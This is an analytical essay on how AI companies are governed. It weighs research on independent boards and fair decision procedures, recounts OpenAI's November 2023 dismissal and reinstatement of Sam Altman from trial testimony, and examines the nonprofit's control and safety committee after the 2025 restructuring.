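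The founders could have set a limit on how often testers get usable advice out of the model, such as 1% of attempts, but the result would then depend on the testers. A beginner might never succeed, while an expert might succeed in 20 of 200 attempts, or 10%. Whoever picked the testers would have a large say in the release, so a precise rule only moves the discretion to someone else. A broad purpose such as benefiting humanity is too general to settle any particular case, even though it applies to all of them.

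Economists call an agreement with gaps like these an incomplete contract. In *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call* (INSEAD Knowledge), the governance scholar Ludo Van der Heyden and two co-authors find such a gap in OpenAI's stop-and-assist promise, because it is unclear how a company with investors could assist a competitor. They also doubt that any six people know enough to decide how fast and how safely AI should develop for everyone's benefit.

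If directors will always have discretion, much depends on choosing good ones. The people who choose them also need good judgement, as do the people who appointed those people. At Anthropic, the chain of appointments leads back to the board that picked the first trustees. McDonnell and Rozenshtein raise the possibility of letting AI safety organisations appoint directors. That might bring more expertise onto Larkfield's board, but the company would be relying on the judgement of whoever runs those organisations.

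Ordinary companies have often chosen directors carelessly. Fogel, Ma and Morck (2021), in *Powerful Independent Directors*, cite a 2003 British review in which almost half of the outside directors surveyed had got the job through friends or personal contacts, and only 4% had been formally interviewed. They also quote chief executives who wanted "non-boat-rockers". Trustees with no stake in a company have less reason than its chief executive to want a quiet board, though they too may favour people they find agreeable.

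### What research on ordinary boards has found

People trying to reform ordinary companies have long pushed for independent directors, who do not work for the company and have no other significant tie to it. If this structure reliably improved decisions, companies with more independent directors should do better.

Bhagat and Black (1998), in *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, carried out the first large, long-term test. They measured a board's independence as the fraction of directors who were independent minus the fraction who were insiders. A board of ten with seven independent directors, two insiders and one former employee would score 0.7 minus 0.2, or 0.5. They scored the boards that 934 of the largest American companies had in early 1991 and compared the scores with several measures of financial performance and growth between 1985 and 1995.

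The companies with more independent boards did no better. Companies with low profits tended to add independent directors, but Bhagat and Black found no evidence that this helped.

Sonnenfeld (2002), in *What Makes Great Boards Great*, looked at Enron, WorldCom and other companies that had recently collapsed or fallen into scandal. Their boards had met most accepted standards. Directors came to meetings, owned shares and sat on the usual committees. Enron had only two insiders on its board, and its other directors included an accounting professor and a former head of the federal futures regulator. Yet board members later claimed that the company's transactions had confused them. Enron also had guidelines on conflicts of interest, but the board's audit committee agreed to suspend them.

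Sonnenfeld concluded that good boards differ from bad ones mainly in how their members treat each other. On a good board, directors trust one another enough to share bad news and argue about it. His evidence is fairly weak. He relies on anecdotes and on *Fortune* magazine's lists of the most and least admired companies, and people tend to admire companies that are already doing well. But he shows that a board can meet the formal standards and still miss a disaster.

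#### Later studies

After these scandals, Congress and the stock exchanges made listed companies appoint more independent directors. *Director Ownership, Governance and Performance* (Bhagat and Bolton, 2010) found that companies with more independent boards performed worse before 2002 but better from 2003 to 2007. Independent boards were also more likely to replace top managers after poor results, so a board's composition seems to affect at least one of its most serious decisions.

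Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007), in *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, offer a reason why the results are so mixed. Because the new rules forced some companies to add outside directors, they could more easily separate the directors' effect from the companies' reasons for hiring them. Adding outsiders made no difference on average, but the effect depended on how hard it was for outsiders to learn about the company, measured by how many stock analysts followed it and how accurately they predicted its earnings.

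Where outsiders could easily learn about a company, having one standard deviation more of them on the board was associated with a return on assets (profit as a share of what the company owns) 1.6 percentage points higher, but where learning was hard, the return was 2.2 points lower. Analysts may be able to forecast an AI company's earnings, but their forecasts do not help a director judge whether its model is dangerous. For that, an outsider depends heavily on the company's own testers and managers.

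By 2016, researchers were paying more attention to the directors themselves. In *Some evidence on boards*, Ferri (2016) listed skills, expertise, experience and time among the things to study, and asked what was known about them. Fogel and colleagues found that, in data from 1998 to 2009, board independence by itself had no relation to a company's market value relative to its assets. But this ratio was about 6.6% higher where most directors were independent and most of the independent directors were unusually well connected through their past and present jobs. Share prices also fell when one of these well-connected independent directors died suddenly, which suggests that investors valued the directors themselves.

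To explain this, Fogel and colleagues cite Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. Milgram told volunteers to give another person what they believed were electric shocks, and about two-thirds continued to the highest voltage. When a second psychologist criticised the experiment, the volunteers stopped obeying. A well-connected director might similarly have enough credibility to make a board question its chief executive. A later experiment with weaker shocks did not reproduce the effect of dissent, so this explanation is uncertain. A director with wide business connections could also be closer to the people a safety board may have to resist.

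To comply with the exchanges' rules, some companies had to replace directors, while others could reclassify an existing director as independent, for example because that person had left the company's staff at least three years earlier. Bowen and Taillard (2025) compared the two groups and found that return on assets fell by 2.7 percentage points at the companies that replaced directors, relative to the others. Both groups met the same formal standard, but the companies that reclassified directors kept people who knew the business.

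All these studies measure profits or share prices, which are poor measures of safety. Gordon (2008) thinks independent directors can help provide public goods such as accurate disclosure and compliance with the law, and a company's own returns may not reflect these benefits. The studies also do not test what happens when a nonprofit or a trust chooses the independent directors, because stockholders elect them in an ordinary company. They do support a modest version of the claim about judgement: a director's formal independence is a weak guide to how well the board will perform, and the director's knowledge and willingness to disagree are probably better guides.

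### Why good directors need an agreed way to decide

Sonnenfeld thought that boards that merely tightened their rules would be "fighting the wrong war". Yet some of his own advice is procedural, such as giving directors difficult information in time to digest it and evaluating the board's work.

The Los Angeles Times article *A Corporate Board's First Duty Should Be That of a Watchdog* recommends practices that Enron's distinguished board mostly lacked. One is for independent directors to meet several times a year without the chief executive. According to Sonnenfeld's article, however, General Electric, which topped *Fortune*'s list in 2001, had not allowed such meetings under its long-serving chief executive, Jack Welch. A single good practice therefore does not separate good boards from bad ones.

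Most of the research behind the claim about procedure concerns fairness. In the early 1970s, Thibaut and Walker showed that people's acceptance of a court's decision depended on whether they thought the proceedings were fair. Other researchers extended this work to organisations and business strategy. According to *Fair Play Leadership* (Van der Heyden, 2017), people are much readier to accept a decision that hurts them if they consider the process fair, and may reject one that benefits them if they don't. This matters to a safety board because its hardest decisions will cost staff and investors money.

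Van der Heyden divides a fair process into five stages:

- define the question with the people it concerns
- explore the options
- decide and explain why
- carry out the decision
- review the results

At every stage, people must be able to speak without fear of retaliation, and the leader must be willing to change course when new facts appear. He particularly stresses defining the question. For instance, if Larkfield's board asks only whether to release the model on 1 June, it may overlook the option of releasing a safer version in July.

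In *Why fair process makes for better boards* (2017), Van der Heyden calls the advantages of fair play a "scientific social fact", which is too strong. He links fair process with performance by citing a dissertation that compares 15 German factories, which differ greatly from a boardroom in a crisis. He also concedes that people tend to consider a process fair when they like its outcome.

His article on OpenAI divides good governance into "hardware" (legal arrangements), "software" (processes and communication) and "peopleware" (competent people who can work together). Many of the faults it lists at OpenAI before November 2023 have little to do with procedure. The nonprofit and its business shared one board and one mission, the founders on that board had drifted apart, and nobody had replaced three directors who had left. The article therefore supports procedure as one part of good governance,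 along with a sound structure.

### A checklist for grave decisions

Fair process and the ordinary needs of a board meeting suggest eight things that directors should settle before they have to remove a chief executive or stop a release.

| Item | Removing a chief executive | Stopping a release |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Signs that the chief executive misled the board about safety | A test result above a set limit, or an objection from the head of testing |
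| Evidence | Documents and interviews collected by an outside lawyer | The full test report, and a second team's repeat of the worst tests |
| Decider and quorum | A majority of all directors without a conflict of interest | A majority vote, with at least five of the seven directors present |
| Hearing the other side | The chief executive answers the complaint before the vote | The product team challenges the findings and offers alternatives |
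| Advice | Lawyers, and someone who knows how staff are likely to react | A biosecurity expert with no stake in the company |
| Notice to those affected | Staff, investors and suppliers get the same explanation at the same time | Staff and customers hear before the release date |
| Succession | An interim chief executive has already agreed to serve | A named manager runs the delay and looks after customers |
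| Review | Someone independent examines the decision within three months | The board sets a date to end, extend or narrow the delay |

The succession item reflects the need for an orderly transition, which Fortune (2023) calls the goal of any board that replaces its chief executive. The Institute of Directors NZ's *Initial lessons from the OpenAI saga* also advises boards to plan for a breakdown in relations between founders. To decide whom to notify, directors could start by asking who will be affected by the solution or needed to carry it out, a question from INSEAD Knowledge's *Leadership in Wicked Times* (2020).

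Some of these items conflict with secrecy or speed. A chief executive who hears the complaint before the vote can use the time to rally supporters or delete messages. The board could secure the documents first and then give the chief executive two days to reply. If a model already on sale were helping someone make a pathogen, even two days might be too long, so the procedure could let the board's chair suspend the model at once, provided the full board met within a week.

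#### Two missing items at Larkfield

Suppose Larkfield has a trust whose trustees chose four of its seven directors, and investors cannot remove those four. The four vote for a three-month delay, and the other three vote against it. The board has the full test report and an expert's advice, names a manager to run the delay and sets a review for six weeks later. But it does not hear from the product team, and it does not tell staff or customers about the delay before the release date.

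The board votes on a Monday, two days before the release. On Wednesday morning, a group of hospitals cannot find the model they had arranged to start using. Larkfield's sales staff, who promised it to them, don't know why either. The head of product then tells the staff that her team could have built a filter for the dangerous answers in six weeks, and that the directors never asked. By Friday the hospitals are threatening to sue and several senior engineers are about to resign. One of the four directors decides that the board acted rashly and changes her vote. The model goes on sale the following Monday, without the filter.

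Now suppose the board completes both missing items. It hears about the filter and the hospitals before it votes, arranges for the hospitals to keep using an older model, and tells them and the staff on Monday evening. The engineers build the filter. By the six-week review, the testers have made another 200 attempts, and all have failed. The directors still need judgement, because this doesn't prove the filter is perfect, but they have good grounds for ending the delay early. The delay then costs Larkfield $75 million instead of $150 million.

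In both versions, the directors have the same powers and are right that the model is not ready. The invented case shows how a board can lose a decision that it had the authority and good reasons to make, but not how often this happens.

### How defenders of structure reply

Structure determines who carries out the procedures and exercises the judgement. If investors elect all seven of Larkfield's directors and want the $150 million, the board could complete every item on the checklist, keep staff and customers well informed, and still vote to sell a model that gives advice on pathogens.

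Incentives also affect judgement. A director whose shares would gain $10 million from a quick release may sincerely find six successes in 200 attempts reassuring. Bhagat and Bolton found that companies performed better when their directors owned more stock, both before and after 2002. This is good for ordinary investors, but it also suggests that directors pay attention to what they own, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for creating its trust.

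Tallarita pointed out that outsiders can hardly judge a future director. According to Sonnenfeld, Kmart's board included six current or recent heads of very large companies when the retailer ran into trouble. A regulator can at least read a charter to see who elects the directors. Founders also cannot pass their judgement on to their successors. Procedure helps a little more, because it produces minutes and reports that someone can check afterwards, but it also depends on who leads it. Van der Heyden writes that "no process survives a bad leader" and accepts that a new leader usually changes the process.

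Defenders of structure can also argue that procedure is part of structure, since a company can write the checklist into its bylaws. But a board can normally adopt a procedure within a week, while changing who elects the directors may require a stockholder vote. The board can drop its own procedure just as quickly, however, and companies' voluntary safety frameworks share this weakness. A binding procedure lasts longer, but opponents can challenge decisions that breach it. If Larkfield's rules required 24 hours' notice of a meeting and one director got only 23, an angry investor might use that to try to overturn the delay.

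### Where the two sides disagree

Most people on both sides see some value in the other's concern. Van der Heyden wants sound legal arrangements as well as good processes, and a defender of nonprofit control or a trust can accept that a board needs capable people. The two sides disagree about what is most likely to go wrong at an AI company.

If directors are unlikely to give up a profitable release, a better decision procedure will do little, and the company needs someone else to choose its directors. If they are willing to give it up but likely to misread the evidence or lose support within days, more protection from investors will not solve the problem. Research on ordinary boards cannot show which danger is greater at AI companies, because it did not test whether boards would give up profit to protect the public. Better evidence would come from directors with both the legal power to put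 a mission first and the will to use it, as OpenAI's board appeared to have in November 2023.

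## Does formal power hold in a crisis? OpenAI's board in November 2023

On Thursday 16 November 2023, four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit signed a document dismissing the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. They had clear legal authority to dismiss him, and no investor could remove them for it. By the following Wednesday, Altman had his job back and three of the four directors were leaving the board.

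Most of the detail comes from people who testified under oath in *Musk v. Altman*. Nearly all of them had taken a side in November 2023. The jury never ruled on their accounts, because it decided only that Musk had sued too late.

### The board before the vote

At the start of 2023 the board had nine members. The venture capitalist Shivon Zilis, the former congressman Will Hurd and Reid Hoffman left during the year, and the board did not replace them. Of the six who remained, Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman, ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three were independent directors with no OpenAI shares: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre.

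Four votes are a majority on a board of six but not of nine, so the empty seats made the dismissal possible. In his October 2025 testimony (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), Sutskever said that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it had not been feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". OpenAI's legal structure did not change in that time, but a few resignations decided whether the board could use its most important power.

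The independent directors had come to doubt what Altman told them. Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. She first heard of it after an employee asked another director whether the board knew, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. McCauley accused Altman of misleading another director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley had once been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure, but it worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, and she said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what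 the CEO was telling us."

Altman disputes this. He told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

#### The 52-page memo

After Sutskever raised his concerns with the independent directors, one or more of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked him for screenshots to support them. He wrote a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He sent it only to the three independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak and thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) describes a year of collecting evidence, but in his deposition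 Sutskever said that he had considered the removal for a year and that he wrote the memo at the directors' request.

Most of the screenshots, perhaps all, came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever believed her and checked very little. The memo included a claim that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. OpenAI's lawyer went through a list of people named in the memo and asked Sutskever why he had not spoken to any of them. "It didn't occur to me," he answered. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to several colleagues, but did not know whether anyone had.

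The accusations may still be true. Murati had put some of her complaints in writing in September 2022, apparently for Altman to read. At the trial she testified that he was "creating chaos" and at times deceptive with her and others (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). So the directors had a first-hand witness, but they relied heavily on her, and she turned out not to want the result.

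### Five days

#### Friday and Saturday

The directors told Altman that he was fired on a video call on Friday 17 November, minutes before announcing it publicly. He testified that he was completely shocked and had warned them that a blog post was "a terrible way to execute it", according to Lopatto (2026). They replied that it was too late to stop.

In the announcement published that day (OpenAI, 2023), the directors gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. They gave no examples. They named Murati interim chief executive and said they expected a "seamless transition". Brockman would lose the chairmanship but keep his job and report to Murati.

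Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had received almost no warning. At a staff meeting, Sutskever defended the decision and denied that it was a hostile takeover. An internal memo to staff, which Axios obtained, ruled out malfeasance as the cause but gave no other explanation. McCauley testified that the directors, meanwhile, heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them of "an evil coup".

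By Saturday, Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital were trying to bring Altman back. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that reportedly valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. (It closed the following February, at a valuation of $80 billion.) The board began to discuss reinstating him.

Executives told the directors that losing Altman would destroy OpenAI, and that this destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think this was such a case.

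Sutskever also described a proposal, made that weekend, for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, though he did not know which side had suggested it. The directors held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the idea was dropped almost at once. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about it and remembered the other directors as much more supportive. This is one participant's recollection, but it suggests that the board looked for a successor, or another company to take over, only after it had dismissed Altman.

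#### Sunday and Monday

On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati wanted to rehire both men, but the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video streaming site Twitch. A catalogue of trial exhibits on Hugging Face lists the Slack message in which Toner announced the appointment to all staff.

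Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, describes 78 texts that Murati and Altman exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning. She told him things were "very bad", that the directors had taken her through all their reasons, and that they "don't care if everyone quits". In a new statement that Sunday, the directors called the dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI" and said Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. The statement was firmer than Friday's announcement but still gave no example of his lack of transparency.

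Nadella then hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI unit and offered to take every OpenAI employee who wanted to come. On Monday staff signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the board resigned. Counts of the signatures differ, probably because more arrived during the day. Fan and Nguyen quote nearly 670 out of some 700 employees, Field gives more than 750, and another widely quoted count is 745 out of 770. The two counts that include a total both show that about 19 in 20 employees had signed.

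Murati's name came first on the employees' letter. Sutskever had wanted Altman dismissed for a year, but he signed too, three days after the board announced the dismissal. He testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

#### The settlement

On Tuesday 21 November the two sides agreed on Altman's return. Three people would form an initial board: Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four existing directors to keep his seat. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

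Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, along with three new directors who had led large organisations. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she worried about the new directors because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who had left.

### What WilmerHale concluded

Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw the investigation. They interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale, Taylor reported in an update (OpenAI, 2023). WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

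OpenAI published the committee's summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that a breakdown of trust had led to the dismissal, and that the board's public statement had described its reasons accurately. The board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. It had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

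WilmerHale criticised the board for acting on an "abridged timeframe", without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. It found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

That last phrase is less favourable to Altman than it sounds. A board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts, even if his conduct does not require it. WilmerHale could therefore have reached the same conclusion while thinking the dismissal reasonable. It is unclear from the summary whether WilmerHale thought so.

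OpenAI never published a report, so outsiders cannot check the summary against the evidence. Both members of the committee also owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Taylor told reporters that the review had found the old board "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

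The new board also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and added committees, including one on the mission. The hotline might have helped in 2023, when one executive supplied most of the directors' evidence and another passed it on to them.

### How far safety was the reason

The directors did not claim that they had acted to stop a dangerous model. Toner said there was "no one single cause". The fullest list of reasons she gave under oath covered Altman's honesty and candour, his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of board processes, and two executives' concerns about his management. Murati called her concerns "completely management related". These accounts are consistent with WilmerHale's finding.

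But some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati testified that Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. Sutskever's memo included a similar accusation about GPT-4 Turbo. He admitted in 2025 that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review, or whether Altman had opposed it. The memo also described what Jason Kwon, another executive, had thought about the matter, but Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, who might have been able to settle the memo's most serious charge.

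David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert, was asked to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and lied about it. He said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be harmless. Because the question was hypothetical, his answer is not evidence that Altman did either.

Safety was probably an indirect reason for the board's decision. A nonprofit board can hardly oversee safety if it doubts what the chief executive tells it, and McCauley testified that the directors thought the stakes were about to get much higher. In a December 2023 interview reported by Fortune (2023), Toner described the aim more broadly as making OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". The board was trying to replace a chief executive it could not supervise, and every board has the power to do that, including those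 of ordinary companies. The evidence does not support treating the episode as a test of whether a board can stop an unsafe product.

### Why the board lost

Nobody overruled the directors. They could legally have kept their seats and left Shear in charge, and Altman needed their agreement to return. But they could not make anyone work for them or make investors supply cash and computers.

One explanation is therefore that the board lost because staff and capital could leave. Microsoft had offered employees jobs under Altman, the boss they wanted. Many also had shares to sell, which would have been worth little if the staff left. Brockman and the three researchers resigned on the first day, too early for the board's delay in explaining itself to have been the reason. Even thorough preparation probably would not have kept Brockman. Sutskever's change of mind also fits this explanation, and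 he testified that he had not been worried about his own shares. Some readers will doubt that testimony because his stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, by his own estimate, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

The rival explanation is that the board handled the dismissal badly. It said little about its reasons, had not prepared its allies and had not settled on a successor. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Although he worked with employees every day, he misjudged their reaction and had not expected them "to feel strongly either way".

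Murati is the best example of an ally the board had not prepared. She had supplied much of the evidence, and the directors had announced her as chief executive. Yet she told them she did not want to serve unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati could have legitimised it herself by telling her team what she had told the board, but did not realise she had that influence. Each side expected the other to explain the dismissal to the staff, and neither did. They would have discovered this if they had agreed a plan before the vote.

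The staff letter supports the procedural explanation less than it seems to. The signatories complained about "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman" and about the replacement of Murati. But people tend to find a process unfair when they dislike its result, and Murati had been reluctant to stay. Fuller reasons might not have persuaded people either. Murati had heard all of the board's reasons by Sunday night and was still hoping that Nadella could "help undo this".

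The timing slightly favours the procedural explanation. Four people left on Friday, but almost everybody else threatened to leave only on Monday, after three days in which the board had given no example of what Altman had done wrong and had appointed two interim chief executives. *The New Yorker* reported in 2026 that a communications consultant, lawyers and former colleagues helped Altman plan his return that weekend. The directors seem to have had no comparable help.

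The two explanations are compatible. Employees' freedom to leave gave them power over the board, and the board's handling of the crisis made it easier for them to unite against it. A better-prepared board would probably have faced fewer threats of resignation, but we can't test whether it would have faced few enough to survive.

### The checklist applied

The eight items that a board should settle before it removes a chief executive show where OpenAI's directors were weakest.

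| Item | What the directors did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Acted on "a pattern of behavior", with no test set in advance | Missing |
| Evidence | Relied heavily on a memo built mostly from one executive's screenshots | Partly met |
| Decider and quorum | Four of the six directors signed | Met, with doubts about conflicts |
| Hearing the other side | Told Altman when the decision was already final | Missing |
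| Advice | Had advisers, but badly misjudged the staff | Partly met |
| Notice to those affected | Gave staff and investors no useful warning and one general reason | Missing |
| Succession | Named Murati without making sure of her support | Partly met |
| Review | Accepted an investigation only as part of the settlement | Missing |

The doubts about conflicts concern Toner and Sutskever. In October 2023, Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever found this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. Altman had also reportedly reduced Sutskever's role that October. So two of the four had personal reasons to want Altman removed. D'Angelo and McCauley would still have agreed without them, but agreement between two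 people is weak grounds for dismissing the head of a company worth $86 billion.

#### What a better procedure could have changed

The independent directors could have hired an outside lawyer as soon as Sutskever came to them. The lawyer could have secured the documents and interviewed Kwon, Lightcap and the others named in the memo. The board would then have known which charges it could prove. It could have given Altman two days to reply, asked Murati for a firm yes or no, and lined up someone else if she refused. When it fired him, it could have given staff and Microsoft two or three documented examples of what he had done.

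The main objection to giving notice is that the board needed secrecy. Sutskever feared that Altman would make the discussions disappear, which was reasonable because the directors who wanted to remove him had only four of the six votes. Two days' notice would have given Altman time to try to persuade one of them to change sides. If he had succeeded, the board would have split three to three and he would have stayed.

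Yet Sutskever did change sides within three days of the announcement. If the majority could not have survived two days of argument before the vote, it was unlikely to last through five days afterwards with the whole company watching. Had Altman won over one of its members in private, the board would have failed with less damage, and it might still have bargained for better reporting or for new directors in the three empty seats.

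The directors were already talking to Murati, their choice as successor to Altman, and a frank conversation with her before the vote would probably have mattered most. If she had then told the staff on Friday afternoon what she had seen, the board would have had the support of an insider whom people knew, and the staff letter would have lacked its first signatory. If she had refused, the board could have postponed the vote.

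### The same facts in a PBC or under a trust

If OpenAI had been an ordinary PBC in 2023, the four directors could still have lawfully dismissed Altman. A PBC's duty to balance interests adds almost nothing to this power. But Microsoft, the other investors and the staff with shares would normally have held the votes to replace the directors. They could have done so over the weekend if the charter allowed them to act without a meeting, and nobody would have needed to threaten to resign. Knowing this, the directors might not have tried to dismiss Altman.

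The PBC has an advantage here, because investors usually appoint experienced directors, and Sutskever blamed inexperience for the rush. Directors chosen by investors might have demanded proof, warned Microsoft and found a successor. But they would also have been least likely to dismiss a chief executive who was making those investors a lot of money.

A trust that controlled a majority of the board would have protected the four directors from investors about as well as the nonprofit did. It would not have stopped the staff from leaving or made Nadella's offer less attractive. If the trust had a kill switch like Anthropic's, a supermajority of stockholders might have used it within days. Fried and Reiter would see that as a strength, because the owners could have ended the crisis without a threat of mass resignation.

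The trust would have helped most in the settlement. OpenAI's directors had to bargain over who would replace them while nearly all their staff threatened to leave. With a trust, they could have resigned and left that choice to trustees who had not dismissed Altman and were not under attack. The trustees would have had to accept Altman's return if they wanted to keep the staff, but in exchange they could have demanded new directors with experience of AI safety and a published investigation. To do this they would have needed to know what Altman had done, and they would have had to spend the weekend finding out if the directors had told them as little as they told everyone else.

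## Does oversight reach the decisions that matter? OpenAI since 2025

In 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive but could not keep him out. The restructuring of October 2025 preserved a more modest power that a board could use without causing a crisis, by which a committee of the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, can hold back a model. But the committee's members can act only on what they hear about, and OpenAI's most serious known incident of 2026 happened during internal testing rather than after a release.

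### From the first plan to the settlement

Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began reviewing OpenAI's plans on 9 October 2024. The plan OpenAI published that December would have left a separate charity with what Not for Private Gain called "no explicit connection to AI safety or security". Jennings hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by both attorneys general. This is her own office's account, but it is plausible because either of them could have challenged the original plan in court.

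Critics kept objecting to the revised plan. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI replied that many of their legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". The attorneys general later told OpenAI that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely, and that their offices would enforce this. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the attorneys general decided not to challenge the deal because of private negotiations and changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in a mental health crisis. California signed its agreement on 27 October 2025, and Delaware announced its terms the next day.

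### What the nonprofit controls

The Foundation received about 26% of the company, then worth $130 billion, according to KPBS (2025). OpenAI has since sold more shares. Not For Private Gain (2026), a September review of OpenAI's compliance with the settlement, estimates that the March 2026 funding round may have reduced the stake to 22.3%, though it would have been worth more, at about $190 billion.

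The Foundation's control comes from a separate class of shares, Class N, so it does not shrink with the Foundation's stake. As long as the Foundation holds these shares, it alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. The California Attorney General's agreement uses the word "sole" only for appointments, so it leaves open whether other stockholders can also remove a director. The Foundation must approve in writing any change to the PBC's mission, any sale of its material assets and, with an exception for some acquisitions, any new stock that carries a vote on directors.

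The Foundation may also give up its Class N shares. Its board would make that decision, and most of the board's members also sit on the board of the company they would be releasing from the Foundation's control. The Foundation must give Bonta's office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control. Bonta can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the deal, but the agreement gives him no veto, so to stop it he would have to persuade the directors or sue.

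#### The mission-only rule

Directors of an ordinary PBC balance profit against other interests, but on safety and security, OpenAI's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission and disregard "the pecuniary interests of stockholders". If Larkfield had the same rule, its directors could not count the $150 million that a three-month delay would cost stockholders. They could still argue, as a nonprofit's directors could, that the sales would pay for work that serves the mission.

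The rule covers only safety and security, so directors still balance competing interests as usual when they decide on pricing or hiring. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on who decides what counts as a safety issue.

#### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation, not the PBC. It oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and a contract with the PBC gives it "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend all the board's meetings.

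Kolter also receives whatever safety information the PBC's directors receive. If managers don't pass an engineer's warning on to those directors, the clause gives Kolter no right to it.

The PBC must also lend the Foundation staff and resources free of charge, and if the two disagree about how much the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides. On paper, the directors could therefore give the committee its own investigators at any time.

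### What the committee has done

When the settlement came out, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that he saw "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit". But the directors who dismissed Altman had tried to impose those values.

Kolter gave a better answer under oath in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He described "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or data before its final review, and that this had also delayed a model. He also said that nobody had pushed back.

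Kolter's sworn testimony is stronger evidence than a press release, but it leaves out the details an outsider would most want. Not For Private Gain points out that the public still lacks details of when and why the committee used its powers. A delay could mean a week's wait for a missing report or three months' work on a model that had given advice on pathogens. The lack of resistance is also hard to interpret. Managers may have accepted seriously disruptive delays because they respected the committee's authority, or minor ones because they were not worth an argument.

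The informal delays are perhaps the more encouraging part. A committee that can delay a release by asking for more data does not have to win a confrontation, and the delay gives staff no reason to threaten to resign. This works at release because the company has to come to the committee. At earlier stages, the committee has to know there is something to ask about.

### What the critics found

Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI on 20 commitments. It judged five met, one partly met and three potentially breached. Two were not yet due, and one was too uncertain to rate. It "presumed" that OpenAI had kept the other eight, mostly because nothing public suggested a breach. Outsiders must therefore take much of the settlement on trust, which is a criticism in itself.

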